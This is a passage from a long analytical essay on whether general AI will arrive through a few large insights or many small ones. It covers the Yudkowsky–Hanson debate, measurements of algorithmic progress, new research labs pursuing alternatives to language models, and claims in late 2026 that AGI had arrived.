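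The analogy is a good argument against approaches in which a designer has to understand each part. It is a weaker argument against gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights together and so can fit the parts to one another without anyone understanding how they interact. A simple training procedure could therefore produce a mind as messy as a city.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took it as evidence for his side. The previous version used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, and became stronger than any person after three days. It played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go than the previous version had with it. DeepMind built it without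 buying specialised components from other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them.

Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He said he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because events had been more extreme than his position.

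Hanson replied that one big advance is weak evidence about the general pattern, just as one big earthquake should not much change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. This is a reasonable answer to the argument from speed, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's other observation, that the program got better as its design got simpler, which one would not expect if progress came from adding components.

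The evidence from Go is limited because the rules are exact, every game has a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of games. Few jobs are like that. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson granted that AlphaGo was an unusually large advance, but thought it fitted the pattern of the previous 70 years of computing. He gave the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 as a typical case of innovation. Their rise was not perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total. Large insights also usually need many small ones to make them work, which smooths progress further.

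Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, which looks much too long given the systems of 2026. He could still be right about lumpiness, because many small steps can come quickly.

### The citation test

In his 2018 reply, Hanson proposed a test. If a few big advances account for an unusually large share of progress in machine learning, a few papers should also receive an unusually large share of the field's citations.

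Because fields differ in how much they cite, a paper in *Science* that Hanson quoted divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 100 citations in a field that averages 20 then counts the same as a paper with 15 in a field that averages 3. After this adjustment, most fields have nearly the same spread of citations. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look much like the rest, and said that a clear deviation could change his mind.

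Hanson soon added a caveat to the post: citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field instead of how large it is. For example, the three best advances might be worth 100, 2 and 1 in one field, and 3, 2 and 1 in another. If citations depended only on rank, both fields would have the same pattern of citations. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way and wanted to see evidence. He also suggested that the value of patents might be a better measure.

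This weakness seems more serious than Hanson allowed. If the spread of citations is the same in nearly every field, either nearly all fields are equally lumpy or citations don't reflect the differences. Only an independent measure of lumpiness could settle which is true, and that measure would make the citations unnecessary. In the 2019 interview, Hanson himself said that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't reflect.

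The test also assumes that Yudkowsky can be right only if AI is lumpier than other fields. According to the wiki page *Lumpiness*, it is unclear why ordinary lumpiness would not be enough, since citations are already distributed very unevenly.

Hanson proposed the test but did not run it, and eighteen months later he was still arguing from the pattern across all fields. Its result would have been weak evidence for either view.

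Many small insights could still lead to a sudden jump in results. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements each left the yield at zero but together produced an explosion of 22 kilotons.

A single idea could also produce smooth progress, which anyone looking only at the curve could easily mistake for the effect of hundreds of ideas. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the possibility that intelligence comes from one simple algorithm. If researchers have not found it, progress might jump when they do. If they already have it, they probably just need enough hardware to run it, and progress might be smooth.

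### How much better the methods got

A more direct approach is to measure how much each innovation contributed. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the scaling laws in which methods also improve over time, and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months. Methods therefore became about 2.8 times more efficient each year. Growth in compute contributed even more than better methods did. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain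 implied by this study at about 22,000-fold.

That total is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, a halving every 14 months would give about a 380-fold gain, and a halving every 5 months about a 17 million-fold gain. Methods also improved as budgets grew, so their effects are hard to tell apart in historical results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

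Other estimates of the yearly rate are close to this one, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months and notes that one is for the cost of running models, while the other two are for the cost of training them.

A steady rate of improvement could also come from a few innovations or many. In a paper first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues investigated this by training small networks with and without particular innovations.

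### Removing innovations one at a time

The researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component with an older version, retrained the network and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The table gives the gain from each newer component.

| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| A better function inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A better way to mark the position of each word | 1.44 |
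| Rescaling the numbers before each operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A simpler way to rescale them | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the step size | less than 1.05 |
| A more elaborate version of gradient descent | 1.67 |

The gains were not independent, because their combined effect was smaller than the product of the individual gains. The individual gains from the changes to the network and the step-size schedule multiply to about 3.55. But when the researchers reversed all of those changes at once, which roughly recreated the 2017 transformer, they measured a gain of only 1.33. When they also included the move from an older recurrent network to the transformer, the combined gain was 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplication.

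Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may perform much worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. An old component in a modern network may likewise look worse than it was, so testing one component at a time can make a set of small innovations look more valuable than it is.

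When the researchers used individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, the gain from the changes since 2017 was 2.7 instead of 1.33, and the total was 5.9 instead of 7.9. Both totals are still well below what multiplication predicts.

Some innovations are hard to test in small networks, so Gundlach and colleagues used other people's estimates for them. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each word passes through only part of the network, about 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. The historical gain of 22,000 is nearly 300 times larger, so the small innovations measured in small networks could not account for it, even with these estimates included.

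### An advantage that grows

The researchers suspected that some innovations are worth more at larger scale. To check, they trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes: modern transformers, transformers in the style of 2017, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. They then fitted a curve to the best results of each kind:

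loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no amount of training would remove. A larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The value was 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the older transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones. The two kinds of transformer therefore improve at almost the same rate, and the changes made since 2017 give roughly the same small gain at any scale. The LSTMs improve more slowly, so they fall further behind as compute grows.

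The rate at which they fall behind follows from the exponents. If an LSTM gets ten times as much compute, a modern transformer needs only

10^(0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ 5.2

times as much to keep up with it. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 10 ÷ 5.2, or about 1.9, with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, it was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, which by the fitted curve takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute.

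Extending the curves gives transformers an advantage over LSTMs of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with older transformers sized according to Kaplan's advice and got an advantage of 352 times.

The Chinchilla correction, a shift to smaller networks trained on more data, also becomes more valuable with scale. The old and new advice give similar results for moderately sized networks, but following the old advice wastes more compute as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 3.7-fold gain for 2023 from the published formulas, without training networks to measure it.

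### Dividing up the gain

The estimated total for 2023 is 3,360-fold, and it has three parts:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two factors multiply to about 1,300, which is 39% of 3,360 on an ordinary scale but 88% on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic scale is better because the gains multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each innovation gets the same share in any order. On an ordinary scale, its share would depend on the order of counting. If the small changes come first, they raise the efficiency from 1 to 2.6, an increase of 1.6. If they come last, they raise it from about 1,300 to nearly 3,400, an increase of about 2,100, which is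 more than half the total.

Each change's share of the total gain depends on the amount of compute. With little compute, the gain from the transformer would be much smaller, while the gains from most of the small changes would stay about the same. Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain from better methods could be as low as 20-fold at 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards. By comparison, chip performance would have improved 32-fold over ten years if it had doubled every two.

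They also depend on the starting point. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with a larger budget each year and changes nothing else. Compared with LSTMs, the method's efficiency seems to rise by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. Compared with ordinary transformers, its advantage stays at twofold. Someone who used the first comparison might infer a steady supply of new ideas, although nobody had found any.

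Starting with LSTMs also leaves the ideas that went into them off the list. The 72% figure is for the transformer as a single innovation, although the 2017 design had several components besides attention and the experiments did not measure their effects separately.

### What each side gains

In Yudkowsky's favor, two innovations account for most of the traced gain, and one of them, the transformer, accounts for nearly three quarters. The estimate of 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and better data and many small, untested innovations could explain the difference. But even if small innovations explained all of it, the transformer would still account for about 59% of the larger total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that long periods of refinement separate rare changes of architecture, which is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 1998. However, the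 period they studied contains only one such change, so it is weak evidence of how often to expect the next.

Hanson can answer that the transformer's gain came gradually. It was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and grew to 352-fold only as companies spent more on chips. Ho and colleagues also estimate that growth in compute contributed more to performance than all the better methods combined. A large insight that needs years of investment to reach its full effect is very different from the kind Yudkowsky expected to let one project overtake the world.

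Hanson's other argument, that AI needs a great deal of content, also has some support. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one publicly documented method of building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of the two and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better text produced a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better methods of building and training models produced a 3.7-fold gain. Most of the improvement in the text came from larger copies of the web and better filters for choosing pages, rather than from facts that people wrote by hand, as in Cyc.

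These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the comparison starts in 2019, when the transformer was already in use. Both studies find fairly modest gains from changes to the model after that. Patel and Han add that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for more low-quality text.

Measures of efficiency leave out what may be the strongest point for many small insights. Patel and Han think that research on models contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all. As training runs grow, memory runs out, and gradient descent's corrections can become so large that training fails. Engineers have found many ways to prevent this. Such a fix may not reduce the compute needed for a small network, so its measured gain could be close to 1, but large runs might be impossible to complete without it. The transformer's 352-fold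 advantage exists only at a scale that these small innovations helped to make possible, yet the decomposition attributes the whole advantage to the transformer.

### How far the measurements reach

The 352-fold figure comes from extending curves to budgets more than ten thousand times larger than those in the experiments, so a small error in the slopes can change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the slopes 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of it. Researchers have also spent much more time learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

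The list of large innovations may be too short. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. The estimated advantage is 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. If either study is right, mixture-of-experts is a large innovation that Gundlach and colleagues counted as small. Other innovations counted as small may also be large, because an innovation whose value grows with scale can look unimportant in a small test.

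The study also stops at 2023 and covers only pre-training. Since then, developers have got much of their improvement from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first models trained this way to reason at length gained as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, though they cost more to run. Forethought's article suggests that this gain probably grows with scale too, because training can reward a model only once it solves some of the problems. It also says that no one has published a measurement of how the gain changes with compute.

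## The search for a missing idea, 2025–2026

Reinforcement learning has supplied much of the recent improvement in language models, but several well-known researchers think current methods still lack something essential. Some have left large companies to look for it, and investors have funded the search. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites an Economist count of 29 new research companies founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code. Their founders disagree about what is missing.

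### Predicting a summary of the world

Yann LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong data and predict the wrong thing. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026.

In his talks LeCun often compares a language model with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second, so the child has taken in

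16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

A child takes in about as much data through sight as there is in all the text used to train a large language model, which nobody could read in a lifetime. LeCun concludes that a machine needs to learn from something like sight. But what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, so most of that data adds nothing new, and children born blind still grow up intelligent.

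Training on video raises the problem of what to predict. A program that predicts every pixel spends much of its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the version for video, training works roughly like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video into lists of numbers, called a representation.
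2. A second encoder, which is a slowly updated copy of the first, does the same for the part that the first could not see.
3. A third network, the predictor, guesses the second representation from the first.
4. Gradient descent reduces the distance between the guess and the real representation.

If a ball rolls past a tree, the encoder can keep the ball's position and leave out the leaves, because leaving them out makes prediction easier. But a representation that never changes is the easiest to predict, so an encoder that turned every video into a row of zeros would have no prediction error and would be useless. One way to prevent this is to use a slowly updated copy as the second encoder. Another is to penalise representations that are too alike.

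To control a robot, researchers then train a predictor that also takes an action as input. The robot encodes its camera view and a picture of the goal, predicts the result of many possible movements, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In an invented example, the goal is encoded as (1, 0), and the predicted results of two movements are (0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). The differences from the goal add up to 0.4 for the first movement and 1.3 for the second, so the robot makes the first, looks again and repeats the process.

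Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2, a 1.2-billion-parameter model. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that the model learned from more than a million hours of video and a million images, and then from about 62 hours of robot data. It controlled robot arms in two laboratories where nobody had collected training data, and completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. It also planned up to thirty times faster than a system built on Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates the future images themselves.

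The small amount of robot data is impressive, but the tasks were short. For longer tasks, the researchers gave the robot pictures of the intermediate stages, so people did some of the planning. H-JEPA, a design that LeCun and four colleagues published on October 5, 2026, is meant to remove the need for that help. It stacks several predictors, each looking further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its predictions become the goals of the next level down.

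AMI Labs wants to extend this beyond physical objects. Transformer gives the example of an office worker who has to break "launch in a new market" into steps, then smaller steps. The company would have a strong case if one method of this kind could plan both a day of housework and a product launch, with much less data than its rivals need. Nothing published so far comes close to planning a product launch. LeCun also has competitors among other developers of world models, since many of these models do generate images. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a machine learning conference in July 2026 that JEPA has a structural advantage over those models, according to Leiphone's *AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026).

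### Learning from experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay from April 2025, he and Rich Sutton argued that AI has little more to gain from imitating people. They wrote that the best human text is running out and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem-proving program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then produced about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

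They wanted four changes to how systems learn:

- A system should learn from one long stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from separate short conversations.
- It should act on the world and observe it directly, for example through sensors or by running experiments.
- Its rewards should come from what actually happens. A person who reads a cake recipe can only reward one that looks good, whereas a person who eats the cake can reward one that works.
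- It should plan with its own predictions of what its actions will cause, and it need not reason in human language.

Sutton presented a more detailed design, called OaK, later in 2025. In this design, a robot in a kitchen might notice some feature of its situation, such as a cupboard being open, and set itself the problem of making that happen. It learns a skill that solves the problem, and then learns to predict the result of using it. With many such skills, it can plan in large steps instead of single movements. It keeps the features that turn out to be useful and builds new ones from them.

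Sutton acknowledged two gaps in the design. Nobody has a good general way for a system to invent useful new features, and neural networks are bad at learning indefinitely. Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated the second problem by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a far simpler model achieves. When they kept resetting a few of the least-used units to random values, the network continued to learn. This suggests that at least one of the gaps may need only a small fix.

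Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June the company made a deal with Google Cloud for chips to build what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September it had also hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II.

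The most relevant published result predates the company's launch. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, a DeepMind team that included Silver and Junhyuk Oh, who now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, described a program that searched for its own learning rule. The rule it found using 57 Atari games beat every rule designed by people on those games and also did well on games not used in the search. If this continues to work, a machine might find the missing idea itself.

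Ineffable would succeed if a system became broadly competent mostly through its own trial and error. This is harder outside games, because an attempt to run a company takes months and produces one result. A system that starts from nothing may also never stumble on a success it can learn from. AlphaProof avoided this problem by starting from a language model, so one of Silver and Sutton's own best examples combines language-model training with trial and error.

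### Searching for programs

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, left Google in late 2024. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced a company called Ndea. Chollet thinks neural networks are good at perception and intuition but poor at exact reasoning about new problems. In his view, a system should write a short program to do that reasoning.

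In the puzzle with green outlines, the program might be "find each closed outline and colour its inside yellow". Two or three examples can be enough to identify it, because few short programs fit them all. A neural network would normally need many more examples to learn the same rule by adjusting its weights.

Searching for the right program is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A language with 50 operations allows 50^10, or about 10^17, programs of ten steps. A computer that tests a million per second would need about 3,100 years to try them all. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 3^10 = 59,049 programs would remain, and the same computer could test them in less than a tenth of a second. Chollet plans to use a network to narrow the choices in this way, then check the candidates exactly and store useful pieces of successful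 programs in a library for later tasks.

Language models were good at narrowing the search. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This method solved 50% of a public set of puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly solved about 5% of a comparable set. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on an unpublished set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

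Chollet called the o3 result a genuine breakthrough. He guessed that the model was searching through written chains of reasoning, which he counted as a kind of program search. People at OpenAI described o3 as a language model trained further with reinforcement learning. On either account, developers had reached a milestone that Chollet designed to reveal the limits of their method, without building the separate system he had in mind. He can still object that they did it much less efficiently than a person would. Ndea will have succeeded if it builds a system that learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do.

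### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet and later OpenAI's chief scientist, helped establish scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, and soon they were all doing the same thing. He did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

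Sutskever's main complaint was that language models generalise much worse than people do. They pass very hard tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

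One improvement he expected was wider use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and training then applies that one score to every step. Suppose a value function puts the chance of solving a problem at 60% before the model tries an approach and at 20% after a thousand steps. The drop suggests that the approach was a mistake, and the model can learn from it without finishing the problem. In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto described a learning method based on such changes in estimates, and neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to use something very similar.

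Sutskever did not think value functions were the missing principle, since a developer can get the same results without them, only more slowly. He wouldn't say what he thought the principle was, but he gave an argument that there is one. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may be relying on inherited knowledge. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argued, they probably have a better general method of learning.

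This seems a reasonable argument, though people don't start mathematics from nothing. They can reuse older abilities, such as judging quantities and imagining space, and they spend about twelve years with teachers and carefully prepared textbooks. Sutskever and LeCun also draw nearly opposite lessons from children, with LeCun stressing how much data a child takes in and Sutskever how little. Both can be right if, for most skills, only a tiny part of what a child sees is relevant, but then more video alone would not give a machine what people have.

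Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of chips that would increase its compute tenfold. The announcement did not give the amount invested, but CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* put it at $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion. Sutskever said SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up", and NVIDIA said it had invested after a rare look at that research.

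Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence (SSI) can check its idea. In August 2026 an investor said SSI was about to release its first model, but no release followed. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document, and so keep learning after training. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) notes that the company had published no model, product or paper in more than two years, and gives an 8% chance that it will release or announce anything in 2026. Nvidia's decision is some evidence that SSI has something interesting, but Nvidia also gains a large customer for its chips.

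Sutskever described his goal as a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. He thought the existing approach would have made some progress and then stalled by then, though it might still earn companies enormous revenue.

### A simple core in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a bolder version of this case in his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that the human brain uses and language models do not. He thinks a small group could find it, perhaps with only a modest number of chips. He guessed that going from the first impressive results to a system far better than people at nearly everything might then take zero to 30 person-years of work.

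Byrnes starts from the observation that people invented farming, physics and space travel, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He attributes this to a general learning method in the cortex and a few connected regions, which he thinks contain almost no knowledge at birth. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus, supply drives like hunger and the wish for company. He expects these drives to be intricate but mostly unnecessary for a capable machine.

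There is good evidence for a general learning method. Besides the rewired ferrets, it includes people who had half their brain removed in childhood and whose remaining half took over the missing half's functions. Sutskever mentioned these cases to Patel as a reason to doubt that evolution fixes the location of each brain region. In people born blind, other senses take over areas that normally handle sight.

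The method may still be complex. Tissue that can do many jobs might use dozens of separate tricks in every part, and the genome has room for thousands. A machine may also need the drives. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Some of what makes people competent may therefore come from the part that Byrnes would leave out. A designer might be able to replace that part, but would need another idea to do it.

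The claim about compute is easier to check. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated that about 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a life up to that age would take

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

That is only about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A thousand chips that each do 10^15 operations per second could perform it in 11 days. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the total would be a hundred times larger. Sutskever also warned that neurons may do more computation than people think.

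This is what it takes to run the right method once. Researchers would also have to try many wrong ones and recognise the right one, and recognising it could be hard in a small laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, so an equally important idea might look like a minor improvement on a few chips. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics cards, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scale. A method that learned from far less data would probably be easier to spot, because the difference should show up even in small experiments.

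The brain is therefore fairly strong evidence for one part of Byrnes's argument, that a much more efficient way of learning is physically possible. It is much weaker evidence that a few people will find it and overtake everybody else within months. It also can't show that language models will fall short, because a different method might reach the same abilities.

### Where the laboratories' leaders stand

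The people running the largest laboratories were less certain than their critics or their advertising implied. In July 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that the chance that scaling existing methods would be enough was about 50/50. In other interviews he has estimated that one or two breakthroughs are missing, and has named continual learning, memory and long-term planning as weak points. DeepMind was working on both scaling and new methods.

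Hassabis gives scaling a 50% chance of being sufficient, which makes him far more optimistic about it than most researchers were in 2025. Marcus nevertheless lists him among the insiders who are "no longer on board" with scaling. If one or two breakthroughs are all that is missing, as Hassabis's answer implies, AGI would come from a handful of large ideas, most of which the field already has.

Sam Altman's position seems to have changed more. In January 2025, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". His bet on an undiscovered successor to the transformer came about fourteen months later, and Marcus called it a significant retrenchment.

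The two statements are compatible, since someone can know how to build AGI with current methods and still expect a better method to be found. But his emphasis shifted from carrying out a known plan to looking for what he called a mega breakthrough. He suggested using AI to help look for it, so current methods might produce their own replacement.

Both men also have a stake in how their answers are received. Sounding confident helps a company raise money for data centres, and talking about breakthroughs helps it recruit researchers who don't want to spend their careers scaling up other people's models.

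### The AAAI survey

The best-known evidence of what other researchers think is still the March 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% doubted that it would. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked at universities and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

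The 475 respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers, because people chose whether to take part. If they had been, and all of them had answered this question, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The AAAI also has a long tradition of research on logic and planning, and elsewhere in the survey about three in five respondents thought symbolic methods should make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. A survey of people who train large language models would probably have produced different results.

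The wording is also quite vague. "Current AI approaches" could have meant only larger pre-training runs, or also the reinforcement learning that had produced o1 and o3 a few months earlier. Respondents who took it to mean only larger pre-training runs can reasonably say that events have supported them, since developers did need more than that.

For the second meaning, the survey is no longer good evidence about where the recipe will stop working, because most of the systems that test the recipe did not exist when people answered. GPT-6 Astra, which came out eighteen months later, relied on established methods, and language models can now carry out many long tasks without supervision. According to Transformer, scaling still works so well that there is little hard evidence it will stop. This does not strictly refute the 76%, because they did not have to say what they would count as AGI. Someone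 who requires a machine to keep learning throughout its life could still give the same answer.

### How the dominant recipe absorbs its rivals

Even if language models lack something, the companies that build them may add it before a rival approach can succeed on its own. They did this with reinforcement learning, which was a separate approach with its own laboratories and famous results and is now a standard stage in training a language model. Chollet wanted programs that search for programs, and language models now write them. Sutskever expected value functions to come into wider use, if companies were not using them already, and these also fit into the existing training process.

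World models may also be absorbed into existing systems instead of replacing them. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world. Meta's team connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and got some of the best results then published for a system of its size on questions about videos, including 84% on one standard test. The result is good for LeCun's encoder, but the team used the encoder as a component of the kind of system he wants to replace.

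The large companies have the advantage of more chips, more engineers and products that people already pay for. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, nearly twice as much as SSI had raised in total by then. Sutskever replied that large companies divide their research among many projects, so they spend less on any one new idea than their totals suggest. He agreed that technical approaches would probably converge eventually. He said that once one company shows that a better learner is possible, the others will know there is something to look for, even though they will not know how it works.

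Byrnes would answer that if the step from a first demonstration to a superhuman system takes a few person-years, the inventor could finish before anyone else has copied the idea. So far, though, copying has been fairly quick. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method.

Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after release, would be harder to add than a value function or a video encoder. A value function changes how developers train a model, and a video encoder changes what inputs it can take, but continual learning would also change how companies test and sell it. Companies now test one fixed set of weights and then serve it to millions of people. With continual learning, each customer might soon have a slightly different, untested model that might have lost some of the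 effects of its earlier training, including the training meant to keep it safe. A new company with no existing product has less to lose by trying this, so it may be the best opportunity for a company like SSI.

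## Claims that general intelligence has arrived, September to December 2026

In April 2026 Greg Brockman said OpenAI had settled the argument about how far text models could go. "It is going to go to AGI," he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. By September he thought OpenAI's models had crossed, or were about to cross, "most people's AGI threshold". He said this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everybody would recognise, but he now found the concept blurry.

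On September 6, three days after the release, Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. Huang's company sells those chips and Brockman's sells the model, so neither is a neutral judge. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agreed that the post sounded like marketing, but thought that several of Marcus's ten requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

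The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community around Goertzel and Wang, then assessed Astra against the tests researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that none of them was generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on a test of operating ordinary computer programs and 57.9% on a set of command-line tasks. The society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, and nobody had tested Astra on some of the other abilities.

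The society also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

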